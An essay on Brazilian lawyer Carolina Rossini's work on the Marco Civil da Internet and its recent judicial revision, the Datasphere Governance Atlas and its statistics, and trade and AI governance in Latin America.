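# Carolina Rossini on data and AI governance from a Latin American perspective

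## Rossini's career and Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights

Carolina Rossini is a Brazilian lawyer who has worked on technology policy for more than 25 years. She directs public interest technology programmes at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and co-founded the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank concerned with how societies govern data. She campaigned for the law on internet users' rights that Brazil passed in 2014, and in 2024 she sat on the council of the Think20, the group of think tanks and academics that advises G20 governments on policy. Her views are of interest partly because she has worked for a telecoms company and a social network, for advocacy groups that often oppose such companies, and as an adviser to governments. Another reason is that she started out in Brazil, which uses foreign companies' technology on a huge scale and has tried to write its own rules for it.

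### Career and present posts

Rossini earned her law degree from the University of São Paulo in 2000. From 2004 to 2006 she taught at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro, where she founded and directed the law school's clinical programme. Her UMass Amherst faculty biography, *Carolina Rossini*, also lists work for Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms group, and Facebook. She spent three years at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as a fellow and project coordinator for the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. She worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and was vice president for international policy at Public Knowledge, which lobbies in Washington on copyright and telecoms.

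She then co-founded two think tanks, the Portulans Institute and the Datasphere Initiative. Her biographies differ on whether she still works for the Datasphere Initiative. UMass Amherst's page refers to her time as a director there in the past tense, while Boston University's undated page, *Carolina Rossini*, lists her as the initiative's director of partnerships and research. The UMass page is probably newer, since it includes her 2024 Think20 mandate and the Boston page does not.

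Rossini now works in public interest technology, which means designing, using and regulating technology for the public's benefit, and training people who can combine technical skill with law and policy. PIT@UMass' *Leadership Team* lists her as programmes director and professor of practice in public policy; the computer scientist Francine Berman directs the initiative. Rossini teaches in the university's master's programmes in public policy and is leading development of a graduate course on public interest technology. She also lectures at Boston University's law school. In February 2025 she became interim executive director of Public Interest Technology – New England, a consortium of colleges and universities founded in October 2023 to train a workforce for the field and strengthen its teaching in the region. UMass Amherst (2025) announced that the appointment would run only until that August.

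### How Brazil wrote the law

The law she campaigned for is the Marco Civil da Internet, Law 12.965 of 2014, also called the Brazilian Internet Bill of Rights. It is part of internet governance, which heads of state at a 2005 United Nations summit defined as the shared principles, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape the internet, developed by governments, the private sector and civil society (quoted in Kashyap, *National Laws and the Internet*). This kind of rule-making is called a multistakeholder process. Companies, civil society groups, academics and technical experts take part alongside governments, whereas only states sign a treaty. The choice of method matters to the Global South, broadly the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, which some writers prefer to call the Global Majority. An open process lets their citizens take part, though it also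 admits large foreign companies.

The Marco Civil started as an answer to proposals for a cybercrime law. *Halftime for the Brazilian press* (2014), a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists, traces it to a young law professor who wanted to start from users' rights instead of crimes. The professor, Ronaldo Lemos, published an article in 2007 calling for a civil framework for the Brazilian internet. He directed the Center for Technology and Society at FGV, the foundation where Rossini had taught. According to an archived version of Wikipedia's *Brazilian Civil Rights Framework for the Internet*, the centre and the Ministry of Justice opened an online consultation in October 2009. The first round ran until 17 December and drew more than 800 substantive contributions, and a second, from April to May 2010, invited comments on a draft text. Souza, Steibel and Lemos (2017), in *Notes on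 the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights*, describe the consultation as the federal government's first attempt to crowdsource a draft bill.

The government sent the bill to Congress in August 2011. Telecoms companies, broadcasters, copyright holders and law enforcement officials opposed it, and several votes planned for November 2012 did not take place. The bill advanced again after Edward Snowden's leaks showed that American agencies had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. The lower house passed it in March 2014 and the Senate on 22 April. Rousseff signed it the next day in São Paulo, just before her opening speech at NETmundial, an international multistakeholder meeting on the future of internet governance.

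Accounts differ on how much the consultation mattered. Inter Press Service's *Brazil Assumes Leadership in Future of Internet Governance* (2014) reported from the meeting that the justice minister, José Eduardo Cardozo, praised the law as innovative in both its method and its content. A few weeks earlier, Magalhães (2014) had complained in *A Curious Case* that politicians and telecoms lobbyists were weakening the draft the public had commented on. The archived Wikipedia page goes further and calls the final text completely different from the 2010 version.

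That last charge looks exaggerated, because the public consultation did shape a central rule. Under the ministry's 2010 draft, a platform that ignored a complaint about a user's post became liable for the harm. During the second round, the drafters replaced this with a rule that made platforms liable only if they disobeyed a court order, and that version survived four years of lobbying to become Article 19 of the law. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil* (2025), a chapter in the Cambridge University Press volume *Defeating Disinformation*, describes this change and a less flattering one on copyright. Rights holders had blocked the bill in Congress, so its sponsors exempted copyright claims from Article 19 until a planned copyright reform, which never came.

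### The main rules, and how Rossini explained them

When the law passed, Rossini was following internet issues at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. She celebrated the law and explained it to an American audience in The World's *Brazil's new Internet 'Bill of Rights' aims to protect the country's privacy*, a report from the week of the signing. She may also have written the English translation in which many foreigners first read the law. The archived Wikipedia page credits her with a translation that went to every participant at NETmundial, although according to a link on the same page, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee distributed it after the event. APC, an international network of civil society groups, attributes the English version to the NETmundial Secretariat and names no translator. Both accounts could be true, since the Secretariat could have distributed Rossini's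 translation, but Wikipedia is the only source that credits her.

Her first point to The World was that Brazil now recognised net neutrality, the principle that a network operator must treat all traffic alike. Article 9, as translated in *Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (Souza, Viola and Lemos, 2017), requires operators to treat data packets equally, whatever their content, origin, destination, service, terminal or application. Operators may slow or favour traffic only for essential technical reasons or to prioritise emergency services. The president defines those exceptions by decree after consulting the Steering Committee and the telecoms regulator.

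Rossini defended the rule by pointing to Netflix, whose films could take up so much bandwidth at peak hours that small producers would not reach their viewers. Article 9 stops network operators from prioritizing a popular service's traffic, so a richer company cannot pay for an advantage over a small producer. It does not, however, limit how much traffic the popular service may generate. The protection therefore depended largely on how broadly the government defined the exceptions, which it opened to another public consultation in 2015 (Internet Society, 2015). The implementing decree followed in 2016.

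On privacy, she told The World that no company operating in Brazil could share personal data or the content of communications without a judicial order. That is right for the content of private messages, but the statute is looser for other data. Article 7 lets a company pass personal data to third parties with the user's free, express and informed consent, or where another law provides for it. Article 10 lets administrative authorities with the proper legal powers obtain a user's identity and address without a judicial order. The rules also apply to foreign companies that collect data in Brazil or offer services to the Brazilian public. Penalties include fines of up to 10% of a group's revenue in the country and suspension of its data activities.

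The law also requires companies that connect people to the internet to store connection logs for one year, recording the time and length of each session and the IP address of the user's device. Commercial websites and apps must store their own access logs for six months, which is the duty Rossini meant when she mentioned Google and Facebook. Neither log contains what users wrote, but an investigator with both can find the IP address behind an anonymous post in the app's log and match it to a subscriber in the connection log. To keep the two logs separate, Article 14 forbids connection companies to record which applications their customers use, and the police need a judge's authorisation to see either log. Even so, companies must keep logs on everyone, not only suspects. Necessary and Proportionate's *State Surveillance of Communications in Brazil and the Protection of Fundamental Rights*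 (2016) treated compulsory retention as one of the main obstacles to private communication in Brazil and found that the authorities widely circumvented the legal safeguards.

None of Rossini's remarks in that report concerned Article 19, which became the most contested part of the law. Index on Censorship's *Brazil* (2014) noted that, in the years before the law, Brazil ranked among the countries that issued the most demands to remove online material. Some Brazilian courts had held platforms liable once they had received a complaint. A cautious company would then remove whatever anyone complained about, since keeping a post online earned it almost nothing and exposed it to damages if the post was unlawful. Article 19 moved the decision to a judge, who had to identify the offending material specifically; the Superior Court of Justice took this to mean that the claimant must supply the web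 address. Besides copyright, the law made one exception, for intimate images published without consent. Under Article 21, a platform is liable if it does not promptly remove them after receiving a notice from the person shown.

### Verdicts on the law

In 2015 Rossini returned to the subject in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Brazilian Internet Bill of Rights*, written with two Brazilian co-authors, Francisco Brito Cruz and Danilo Doneda. The paper was for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and its subtitle presents the law as a human rights framework for the internet. Later scholars use the paper as a source on the law's origins. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil*, for example, cites its account of the online consultation.

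APC found some worrying changes from the original draft in the adopted text, but reported strong support for it among civil society groups. Hoskins (2021), in *Negating Neutrality*, a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, objects more fundamentally that the law gave citizens rights on the internet but failed to confront the economic power behind it. That criticism has some force, because Article 19 sets out when a platform is liable for a user's post, but the statute has very little on how the platform decides what to remove, label or promote. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil* attributes this gap to the time of drafting, when the drafters were worried about courts forcing companies to delete lawful speech and content moderation was not yet a main concern.

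The gap left room for opposite readings. In September 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure on the theory that the Marco Civil already made much content moderation illegal. It would have let social networks remove only a fixed list of unlawful material, which did not include misinformation. Congress rejected the measure and the Supreme Court suspended it on the same night. After Bolsonaro's supporters attacked the seats of government in Brasília on 8 January 2023, many Brazilians blamed social media, and the new government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva wanted platforms to remove more content.

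### What the Supreme Court changed

Two challenges to platform immunity had been pending at the Supreme Court since 2017. In one, a teacher had sued over an online community, and the lower court had ordered the platform to delete it and compensate her. The platform objected to paying because it had deleted the community once a judge told it to. Her case shows that under Article 19, a platform that obeys a court order owes the victim nothing for the harm done before the order.

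The Court (STF) ruled on 26 June 2025 by eight votes to three, according to its summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. Requests for clarification kept the matter open for another year. On 17 June 2026 the judges unanimously approved a consolidated text and made it final immediately, as Coutinho (2026) reported in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*. They held Article 19 partly unconstitutional because its general rule does not sufficiently protect fundamental rights and democracy. The statute's wording is unchanged, but the courts must apply it differently until Congress passes a new law. The rules in the reporting judge's consolidated text, Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, compare with the old ones as follows.

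| Material posted by users | When a platform was liable under the 2014 law | When it is liable now |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general; accounts reported as fake | After disobeying a court order | After ignoring a notice, unless a diligent review leaves reasonable doubt that the material is unlawful |
| Defamation and other attacks on honour | After disobeying a court order | The same, though it may remove the post on notice |
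| Personal e-mail, private messages, closed online meetings | After disobeying a court order | The same |
| Intimate images published without consent | After ignoring a notice from the person shown | The same |
| Unlawful paid advertisements, boosted posts, artificially spread material | After disobeying a court order | Even without notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
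| Mass circulation of listed grave crimes, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and attacks on democracy | After disobeying a court order | For a systemic failure to prevent or remove such material |

WILMAP's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's map of liability laws around the world, classes the decision as one that weakens immunity. The Court has in effect restored as the general rule something close to the notice-and-takedown model that the drafters dropped in 2010. This revives the old worry that cautious companies will remove too much. For the listed grave crimes, under the consolidated text, a platform owes no compensation if a court later restores a post it removed, but it may have to pay if it wrongly refuses to remove one.

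The judges did include some protections for speech. They excluded strict liability (liability without fault) and accepted reasonable doubt as a defence. They also kept the court-order rule for defamation, without which Brazilian politicians and businesspeople might silence critics by sending platforms a letter. Platforms must also set up complaint procedures with due process and publish yearly transparency reports, duties that begin to fill the gap on content moderation. Whether these measures outweigh platforms' incentive to delete content will depend on how lower courts interpret "reasonable doubt", and the regime is too new for evidence on that.

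The Court ruled only on liability. The parts Rossini explained in 2014, namely net neutrality, the judicial order for private communications and the retention of logs, were not before it. The June text applies to events from 5 August 2025 and gave platforms 60 days from the publication of the judgment's minutes to set up the systems needed against the listed grave crimes.

The judges also appealed to Congress to write a better law, while confirming that the president could regulate the matter by decree in the meantime. Lula did so with two decrees that widen platforms' responsibilities, which took effect in late July 2026. Congress had not reached a decision on them by then, Correio do Povo reported in *Sem decisão pelo Congresso, decretos que elevam responsabilidades de big techs*. The organisation ABLE asked for their suspension. According to Machado da Costa (2026), in *Governo regulou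 big techs no escuro, diz ação*, it complained that the government had regulated without analysing the likely impact, and that the rules could favour big tech companies and drive out small platforms. By 28 July the challenges had reached the Supreme Court, where Justice Alexandre de Moraes is handling them, according to Ramalho (2026), in *Por que os novos decretos sobre redes sociais são alvo de ações*. The court ruling and the two decrees have now largely displaced a Marco Civil rule that went through two rounds of public consultation and nearly three years in Congress.

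## Who governs data: the 2022 Datasphere Governance Atlas

By 2022 Rossini had moved from one country's internet law to the wider field of data governance, the rules and procedures for collecting, managing, analysing, using, sharing and disposing of data. Inside a hospital or a company, governance mostly means internal policies, contracts and compliance with the law. Between countries, it means the standards, laws and agreements under which data may cross a border. In April 2022 Rossini and Barbara Lach, a consultant, published *The Datasphere Governance Atlas 2022*, the Datasphere Initiative's first major report and an attempt to list the organisations that influence these rules.

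### One system instead of separate debates

The initiative criticizes policymakers for discussing data in separate groups that pay little attention to each other. From the late 1970s, data policy was mainly about privacy. It also became a trade issue at the end of the 1990s, and has since spread to security, health and development. *Hello Datasphere*, the initiative's framing paper (Bertrand de La Chapelle and Lorrayne Porciuncula, 2022), argues that a remedy for one concern often creates another. Its example is Whois, the public directory of internet domain owners. After the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, registrars hid many owners' details, and people who investigate online attacks lost a source of information.

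They see a similar problem in data localisation, the requirement to keep data inside a country. They cite a count of 67 such measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. Each government acts for its own reasons, but others copy it or retaliate. The rules can also hurt the country that adopts them, because local firms may lose access to foreign cloud services and compliance is harder for small companies to afford than for large ones.

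De La Chapelle and Porciuncula propose treating data, the human groups that handle it and the norms those groups follow as one system, the datasphere. The norms include laws, treaties, contracts, licences, terms of service, technical standards and software code. Their analogy is a flock of birds, in which each bird adjusts to its neighbours and no leader sets the course. However, governments and large platforms can rewrite the rules for everyone else, which makes the outcome even harder to predict. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula conclude that rigid commands from above will work badly and that regulators should adjust rules in small steps. They assume that data behaves this way but do not demonstrate it.

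Douglas Rushkoff, an American writer on media, used the word "datasphere" in a 1994 book. Bergé, Grumbach and Zeno-Zencovich (2018) gave it an academic meaning in *The 'Datasphere', Data Flows beyond Control, and the Challenges for Law*. By analogy with the atmosphere, they used it for all the information on earth that machines can capture and process. They suggested that traditional legal notions could bring order to the field, whereas de La Chapelle and Porciuncula consider the traditional instruments insufficient.

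Some evidence suggests that the separate groups exist, at least among academics. In *Data Governance and the Datasphere Literature Review*, written for the initiative with comments from Rossini, Davies (2022) mapped which terms appeared together in the titles and abstracts of more than 1,300 publications. Legal terms clustered at the edge of the map, away from terms about health care and information systems. Jurisdiction received relatively little attention.

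Among governments, though, the main obstacle may be conflicting interests. Arner, Castellano and Selga (2023), in *The Transnational Data Governance Problem*, attribute the break-up of global data flows to the irreconcilable positions of the United States, the European Union and China. If they are right, better conversation between privacy and trade officials will have limited effect, because the three powers may understand how privacy, trade and security are connected and still disagree about which should come first.

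### A health record that crosses a border

Suppose a Brazilian hospital wants to send patient records to a German university, which will use them to develop a diagnostic tool. A data protection lawyer would ask whether the hospital has a legal basis for sharing them, what it has told the patients, and whether the records will have adequate protection in Germany. These questions concern each patient as an individual, and they largely no longer apply if the hospital makes the records truly anonymous.

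The wider view also covers whether the university can use the records at all, who benefits and what other rules apply. A policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative, a network that advises the G7 and G20, describes how differing protocols and database structures in Brazil's public services prevent systems from working together. The hospital might have to buy the finished tool at a price it cannot afford, and an Indigenous community might object to research on its members' records even if each patient had consented. The research ethics committee, the contract between the two institutions or perhaps a trade agreement could also restrict a transfer that data protection law allows.

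According to Davies, Eke and colleagues found in 2021 that unclear GDPR requirements, and differing interpretations of them, had disrupted international sharing of brain data. They called for an international framework for neuroscience alone. This would be more practical than reforming data governance as a whole, but it would add another specialised set of rules.

As the example suggests, the datasphere concept works better as a checklist than as a guide to decisions. Using it, the hospital would know to consult the community, but not what to do if the community refused and the research might save lives. De La Chapelle and Porciuncula want to maximise the well-being of individuals and societies and share the value of data more fairly, but they give no rule for ranking these aims when they conflict. The concept is also too broad to help a regulator decide whom to regulate first. In her foreword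 to the Atlas, Porciuncula writes that every user of digital technology affects the datasphere.

The agenda has nevertheless reached the United Nations, where a working group on data governance first met in May 2025. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The future of data governance for development*, a report for the group, looks for themes, such as sovereignty, trust and the sharing of benefits, that cut across the group's four tracks. This is close to what the initiative wanted, although diplomats can discuss these themes without using the term "datasphere".

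### What Rossini and Lach counted

The Atlas team found 261 organisations and initiatives between August 2021 and March 2022. They began with online searches and organisations they already knew, then searched a database compiled by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, checked each organisation's partners, and consulted practitioners. They treated 41 intergovernmental bodies, such as the OECD, separately. Each of the other 220 had a website and at least one of four aims: to improve data governance in general, to strengthen privacy and security, to use data for development, or to run a data repository.

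Of the 220 organisations, 135 were non-governmental, 33 were coalitions and 29 were research institutions. Only 13 were private and 10 were governmental. Grouped by aim, the largest number, 89, worked on data governance in general, and 64 ran repositories. More than half hoped to have a global impact, but 137 (62%) had their headquarters in the Global North. Only nine covered Latin America and the Caribbean.

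Rossini wrote in *Mapping organizations in the data governance ecosystem*, an article about the results, that the headquarters figure "arguably informs us where funding, narrative hegemony and skills may be concentrated". She uses "narrative hegemony" to mean the power to set the terms in which everyone else discusses a subject. For example, a group in São Paulo may have a view on health data but find that the conference, the grant and the vocabulary all come from Washington or Brussels.

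### How much the numbers can bear

Her reading is plausible and suitably hedged, but an address is a poor measure of money or influence. The Atlas team did not add up budgets or trace who adopted whose ideas. Davies's review gives her some support on influence, because authors in the United States were cited most, followed by those in the United Kingdom, but it covered only literature in English, which favours the same countries.

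The Atlas team searched in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, which may explain why they found one organisation with a regional focus on East Asia and the Pacific and none for the Middle East and North Africa. Language does not explain the low figure for Latin America, since the search covered the region's two main languages. The figure is nine partly because it includes only organisations that aim to affect the region as a whole. A group working only in Brazil counts as "national", along with dozens from other countries. The Organization of American States and the UN's economic commission for the region are among the 41 intergovernmental bodies. The Atlas therefore probably includes well over nine Latin American organisations.

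Rossini's article contrasts North America, where 50% of organisations (three of six) focus on repositories, with Africa, where 70% (seven of ten) focus on data governance. It treats such differences as an indication of each region's needs and priorities, but percentages of groups this small mean little.

The Latin American results also seem to contain an error. According to the Atlas, the most common sector among the nine organisations is food security, at 14.3%, but no whole number out of nine gives that percentage. It does match one organisation out of the seven in the whole sample that work on food security. The Atlas's figures for the environment imply that three of the nine work in that field, which would make it the most common sector.

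The percentages in the global results are also inconsistent. Those for type and aim use all 220 organisations, but those for geographic scope, activity and sector fit a total of 200. For instance, the 113 organisations with global ambitions appear as 56.5%, but they are 51.4% of 220. The difference does not affect the main conclusions, but the counts are more reliable than the percentages for comparisons across categories.

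The finding that non-governmental organisations drive data governance needs more caution, because the team deliberately left out governments' open data portals and most companies that sell data management services, infrastructure or tools. Yet legislatures pass data laws, and platforms write terms of service that bind billions of people and count as norms of the datasphere under the initiative's own definition. The Atlas is therefore more useful for identifying who campaigns, researches and convenes on data governance than for identifying who makes the decisions.

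The team also relied on what organisations wrote about themselves and did not check whether those organisations achieved their aims. It sent the Atlas to 217 contacts for correction, gave them a week to respond, and received six replies.

### Countries missing from the indices

In 2024 Rossini returned to gaps in the evidence, this time in what governments know about their own countries. *Advancing Global Digital Policy with Data* is a brief she wrote for the Think20 with Rafael Escalona Reynoso and Mariam Chaduneli. It was one of three of her briefs that UMass Amherst (2024) announced that September. It concerns international indices, which rank countries on subjects such as digital readiness and help many governments plan policy. One of them, the Network Readiness Index, omits more than 60 of 195 countries because they lack the necessary data. Most are developing economies, and the brief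 names Sudan, Sierra Leone and Belize among those in difficulty.

The paper lists several causes, including unreliable electricity, a shortage of analysts and poor communication between the offices that collect data and the organisations that publish it. It calls for G20 attention to all of them. Its nine recommendations include a standard roadmap for collecting data, training, the use of AI and cloud computing, and agreements to obtain data from companies and other non-state bodies. A country could then compare its progress with its neighbours' and see where to spend a limited budget.

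The brief acknowledges that a uniform method makes countries comparable but may miss what matters locally, and that faster reporting can mean more mistakes. It recommends a balance in each case but does not say where to strike it, which of the nine steps should come first or who would pay. It also argues that inclusion in an index attracts foreign investment, but cites a consultancy's guide to environmental, social and governance ratings, which is weak support for a claim about whole countries. Its main example, the Network Readiness Index, comes from the Portulans Institute, which Rossini co-founded, so she has an interest in it. Still, the gap in coverage is real, and governments could use better statistics whether or not they care about their rank.

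### The 2025 Atlas

Rossini was not an author of the next edition, *Datasphere Governance Atlas 2025*, but Porciuncula, Tomlinson and Rozo-Paz (2025) thank her in it for her contributions to the Atlas and to the Datasphere Observatory, an online database that now lists 778 organisations. They profile 420 of these in depth. They reviewed and updated the original 220, dropped the intergovernmental bodies and added 62 funders, which the first edition had not covered as a group. The counts by region changed as follows.

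| Region the organisation aims to affect | 2022 (of 220) | 2025 (of 420, including funders) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 15 | 29 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10 | 27 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 17 |
| North America | 6 | 18 |
| South Asia | 3 | 5 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 4 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0 | 8 |

The Latin American count and the total sample both nearly doubled, so the region's share stayed at about 4%. An executive summary in Portuguese, *Atlas de Governança da Datasphere 2025*, followed in May 2026.

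The addition of funders could have made it possible to test Rossini's remark about money, but Porciuncula and colleagues do not report how much money goes to each region. They do show that grants are scarce, as one joint fund supported eight of the more than 800 applications it received.

The Atlas classes 61% of its 420 organisations as focused on the Global South, but the team gave that label to every organisation with a global scope, on the grounds that it affects several regions. The percentages work out at 258 organisations with the label and 213 with a global scope, so only about 45, or 11% of the total, received it for another reason. The method therefore does not support the stronger claim in the initiative's announcement, *2025 Datasphere Governance Atlas*, that the labelled organisations "focus primarily" on Africa, Latin America, or South and Southeast Asia.

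The 62% from 2022 refers to where organisations have their headquarters, so comparing it with the 61% does not show that the field has moved south. The team recorded headquarters again for the 2025 edition but left them out of its key statistics.

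## From trade agreements to AI: international rules and national choice

In 2024 Rossini asked the G20 to develop common standards for AI. Five years earlier she had warned that international agreements could undo internet rules that people had won at home. She gave the warning in an interview about the World Trade Organization (WTO) with Bot Populi, a website on digital policy. The interview is undated, but Rossini mentions about 900 proposals for that year's RightsCon, the digital rights conference she then directed, and RightsCon received over 900 for its June 2019 meeting in Tunis.

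### The warning about trade agreements

According to Rossini, some countries wanted stronger protection than the WTO's agreement on intellectual property offered, but could not get it there because the WTO needs consensus. They negotiated separate deals instead, mostly led by the United States. These deals came to cover telecoms, privacy, cybersecurity and AI in their main chapters. A country that joins one has to implement it within a certain number of years, usually through a federal law that takes precedence over many other rules. Rossini gave the example of a telecoms regulator that adopts a good net neutrality rule. The rule will not prevail if a trade agreement has led to a federal law against net neutrality.

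She also objected to how governments make these deals. Trade negotiations are generally closed, so a country could consult the public for years on an internet law, as Brazil did, and then negotiate the same subject in private. Developing countries each have a vote at the WTO, but they have less power because they import their digital goods. Few campaigners followed the negotiations either, and fewer than five of the 900 or so RightsCon proposals dealt directly with trade.

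How far a treaty overrides national law depends on the country. Rossini's example works because a statute outranks a regulator's decision, but in Brazil net neutrality is part of a statute, the Marco Civil. An ordinary treaty takes effect there once Congress has approved it and the president has issued a decree, and it then generally has the same rank as a federal statute. A new trade agreement could therefore override the Marco Civil's rule. Congress could later override the agreement with another statute, but Brazil would still have obligations to its trading partner and might face a formal dispute and lose trade benefits. Rossini's example illustrates a risk, since she names no agreement that actually forbids net neutrality.

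### What the agreements require

The rules on data flows are better evidence for her view. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, reports that by September 2025, 74 of the 477 trade agreements in a University of Lucerne database had provisions on cross-border data flows, and 44 had rules on data localisation. The first binding rule on data flows came from Latin America, in a 2014 agreement between Mexico and Panama.

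The most influential text in the region is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Chile, Mexico and Peru. It requires governments to let companies send information, including personal information, abroad for their business. It also bars governments from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business.

Governments can still restrict data transfers for a legitimate public policy objective, provided they avoid arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism and restrict transfers no more than the objective requires. Peru would have to meet these conditions if it wanted private clinics to keep patient records in the country. Many agreements also borrow the WTO's general exceptions, which governments have seldom used successfully. Brazil invoked them to defend tax incentives for locally made technology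 as a way to narrow the digital divide. *Navigating the Digital Divide* (Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel, 2024) recounts how a WTO panel accepted that digital inclusion could be a matter of public morals but still ruled against the programme.

Other clauses affect AI more directly. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) of 2020 limits governments' power to demand a program's source code or the algorithms in it. Data Privacy Brasil's *The intersection between AI regulation in the South and digital trade clauses* summarises a discussion of such clauses at a WTO forum in 2023. Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research argued there that the exceptions are too narrow, because they serve regulators and courts acting after the event and cover only known risks. Another speaker, Sofía Scasserra, described food delivery workers in Colombia whose scheduling algorithm kept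 them moving around the city to get work. They won changes by protesting, but she thought the state might have examined the algorithm before it did harm.

An auditor can often detect discrimination without source code, by submitting invented applicants to a system and comparing the results. Mariana Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil accepted that accountability does not always require the code, but feared that some trade clauses are broad enough to cover software interfaces too. If so, they could obstruct even this kind of test. In October 2023 the United States itself withdrew support at the WTO for proposals on data flows, localisation and source code, to preserve "enough policy space" for debate at home. This is close to what Rossini had asked for.

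### Latin America's commitments up to 2026

According to a 2021 count that Morosini and colleagues cite, Latin American countries had concluded 53% of all trade agreements with provisions on e-commerce and data flows. Most of these agreements follow the CPTPP model, which Chile spread through separate agreements with Uruguay, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. Morosini and colleagues call this a potential "development trap", because countries with small digital industries give up policies that might help those industries grow.

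Brazil came late to this model. *O Brasil em meio à corrida regulatória pela governança da economia digital* describes the country's position until 2018 as defensive and strongly shaped by its national agenda for internet governance. Brazil then moved closer to the American approach, and concluded the agreement with Chile and a Mercosur agreement on e-commerce. This complicates Rossini's account, since for years Brazil's internet policy shaped its trade policy. The change came under Michel Temer and Jair Bolsonaro, so national politics mattered as well as foreign pressure.

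Other agreements in the region vary considerably. In Mercosur's agreement with Singapore, the governments promise only to try to work together to promote data flows, and the agreement has no clause on source code (gov.br, *Capítulo 12 Comércio Eletrônico*). Chile's agreement with the European Union bans data localisation, but it also recognises data protection as a fundamental right and lets each side take the measures it considers appropriate, according to slides from the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS, 2025).

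Chile also signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) with Singapore and New Zealand in 2020. It was the first trade agreement devoted entirely to the digital economy, and it includes cooperation on the safe and responsible use of AI. In *Dictamen 25114* (2026), issued in February, a majority of a Costa Rican legislative committee backed joining DEPA. The country's trade ministry had told the committee that membership would remove unjustified barriers and make digital systems more interoperable.

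Rossini's warning therefore applies more strongly to Mexico, which has accepted the USMCA's protection of algorithms, than to Brazil. As of 2023, Brazil had not joined any of the large regional agreements that protect source code, although Rielli reported growing pressure on it to do so.

### The 2024 brief on AI

Rossini wrote *Enhancing Legal And Jurisdictional Interoperability For Artificial Intelligence* with J. Carlos Lara of Derechos Digitales, a Chilean digital rights organisation. She has also sat on the organisation's board, according to her contributor page at Bot Populi. Lara and Rossini distinguish technical from legal interoperability. AI systems are technically interoperable if they can exchange data and use each other's functions. For example, a bank's software might be able to read a credit score that a foreign system produces. Legal interoperability would mean that the laws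 of both countries also allow the bank to use that score.

The T20 Brasil brief defines legal interoperability as the "harmonization" of legal frameworks. Yet it also recommends mutual recognition, under which countries keep their own rules and accept each other's as equivalent. The term therefore covers two policies that affect national choice quite differently.

Lara and Rossini argue that conflicting AI laws raise companies' costs and discourage cooperation across borders. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the cost. They cite a technology industry association's blog for the claim that countries are in a "race to regulate". Maciel notes that companies may limit their services in small or less profitable markets, or leave them, so Brazil could probably insist on its own rules with less risk of this than Paraguay could.

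The brief asks the G20 to do six things:

1. Lead work on a global framework for AI, and convene a multi-year, multistakeholder task force to draw up a roadmap.
2. Support flexible regulation that governments can test and adjust quickly.
3. Develop common standards for data protection, privacy, liability, transparency and accountability, grounded in human rights, and support mutual recognition agreements between members.
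4. Uphold international human rights law while respecting national democratic decisions and existing laws on data protection and access to information.
5. Offer training and technical assistance to developing countries, support sandboxes, and promote South-South cooperation, in which developing countries share knowledge and technology with each other.
6. Bring groups such as Indigenous peoples, women and young people into policymaking, and support regional multistakeholder initiatives.

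Lara and Rossini also give serious reasons to doubt their own proposal. They write that civil society groups are concerned about the need for effective protection of human rights, rather than a lack of harmony between laws. They add that common standards could benefit multinational companies, intrude on sovereignty and prevent countries from adapting rules to their own needs. They state that "regulatory diversity is not inherently harmful", and warn that international cooperation could undermine national rules and promote weak standards.

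Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024) observe in *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* that companies can also exploit differences between laws by moving to lenient jurisdictions, which is a reasonable answer to the point about multinationals. They want common principles on liability, partly so that Global Majority countries do not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Whether harmonisation favours large companies thus depends mostly on how strict the common rule is. Maciel is also concerned that interoperability may strengthen companies that already dominate the market. She thinks some friction can be useful, for instance if a country shares data only for purposes that help its development.

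### An invented example: a credit score from Chile

Suppose a Brazilian bank wants to buy a Chilean company's software for predicting whether people will repay a loan. An assessor in Chile has approved the software after checking its accuracy on Chilean borrowers. Suppose also that Brazilian law requires a further check, on whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same repayment record. Both countries' rules are invented for this example.

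If the two countries adopted identical rules, the company would need only one assessment. But Brazil would have to persuade Chile to add the check on race, or drop the check itself. Even if both countries required the check, software that passed it using Chilean data could fail in Brazil, where an address might reveal more about an applicant's race. The common rule would therefore need to require tests on data from each country where the company sells the software.

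Under mutual recognition, Brazil would keep its law but accept the Chilean approval as equivalent. The bank would get the software just as quickly, but its applicants would lose the check on race. Brazilian developers, who would still have to pass it, might seek approval in Chile instead.

Under separate rules, the company would need a second assessment in Brazil. The assessor could then find the discrimination before the bank used the software. However, the company would have to pay for both assessments, which a multinational can afford more easily than a start-up.

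The real agreement between Brazil and Chile, reproduced in IBET (2022), would not settle the matter. Its e-commerce chapter excludes financial services, which the agreement defines to include credit analysis. Another article lets a Chilean-controlled bank in Brazil send data abroad for processing, subject to Brazilian data protection law and, where required, the regulator's authorisation. These provisions cover where the applicants' data may go but do not address whether their scores are fair.

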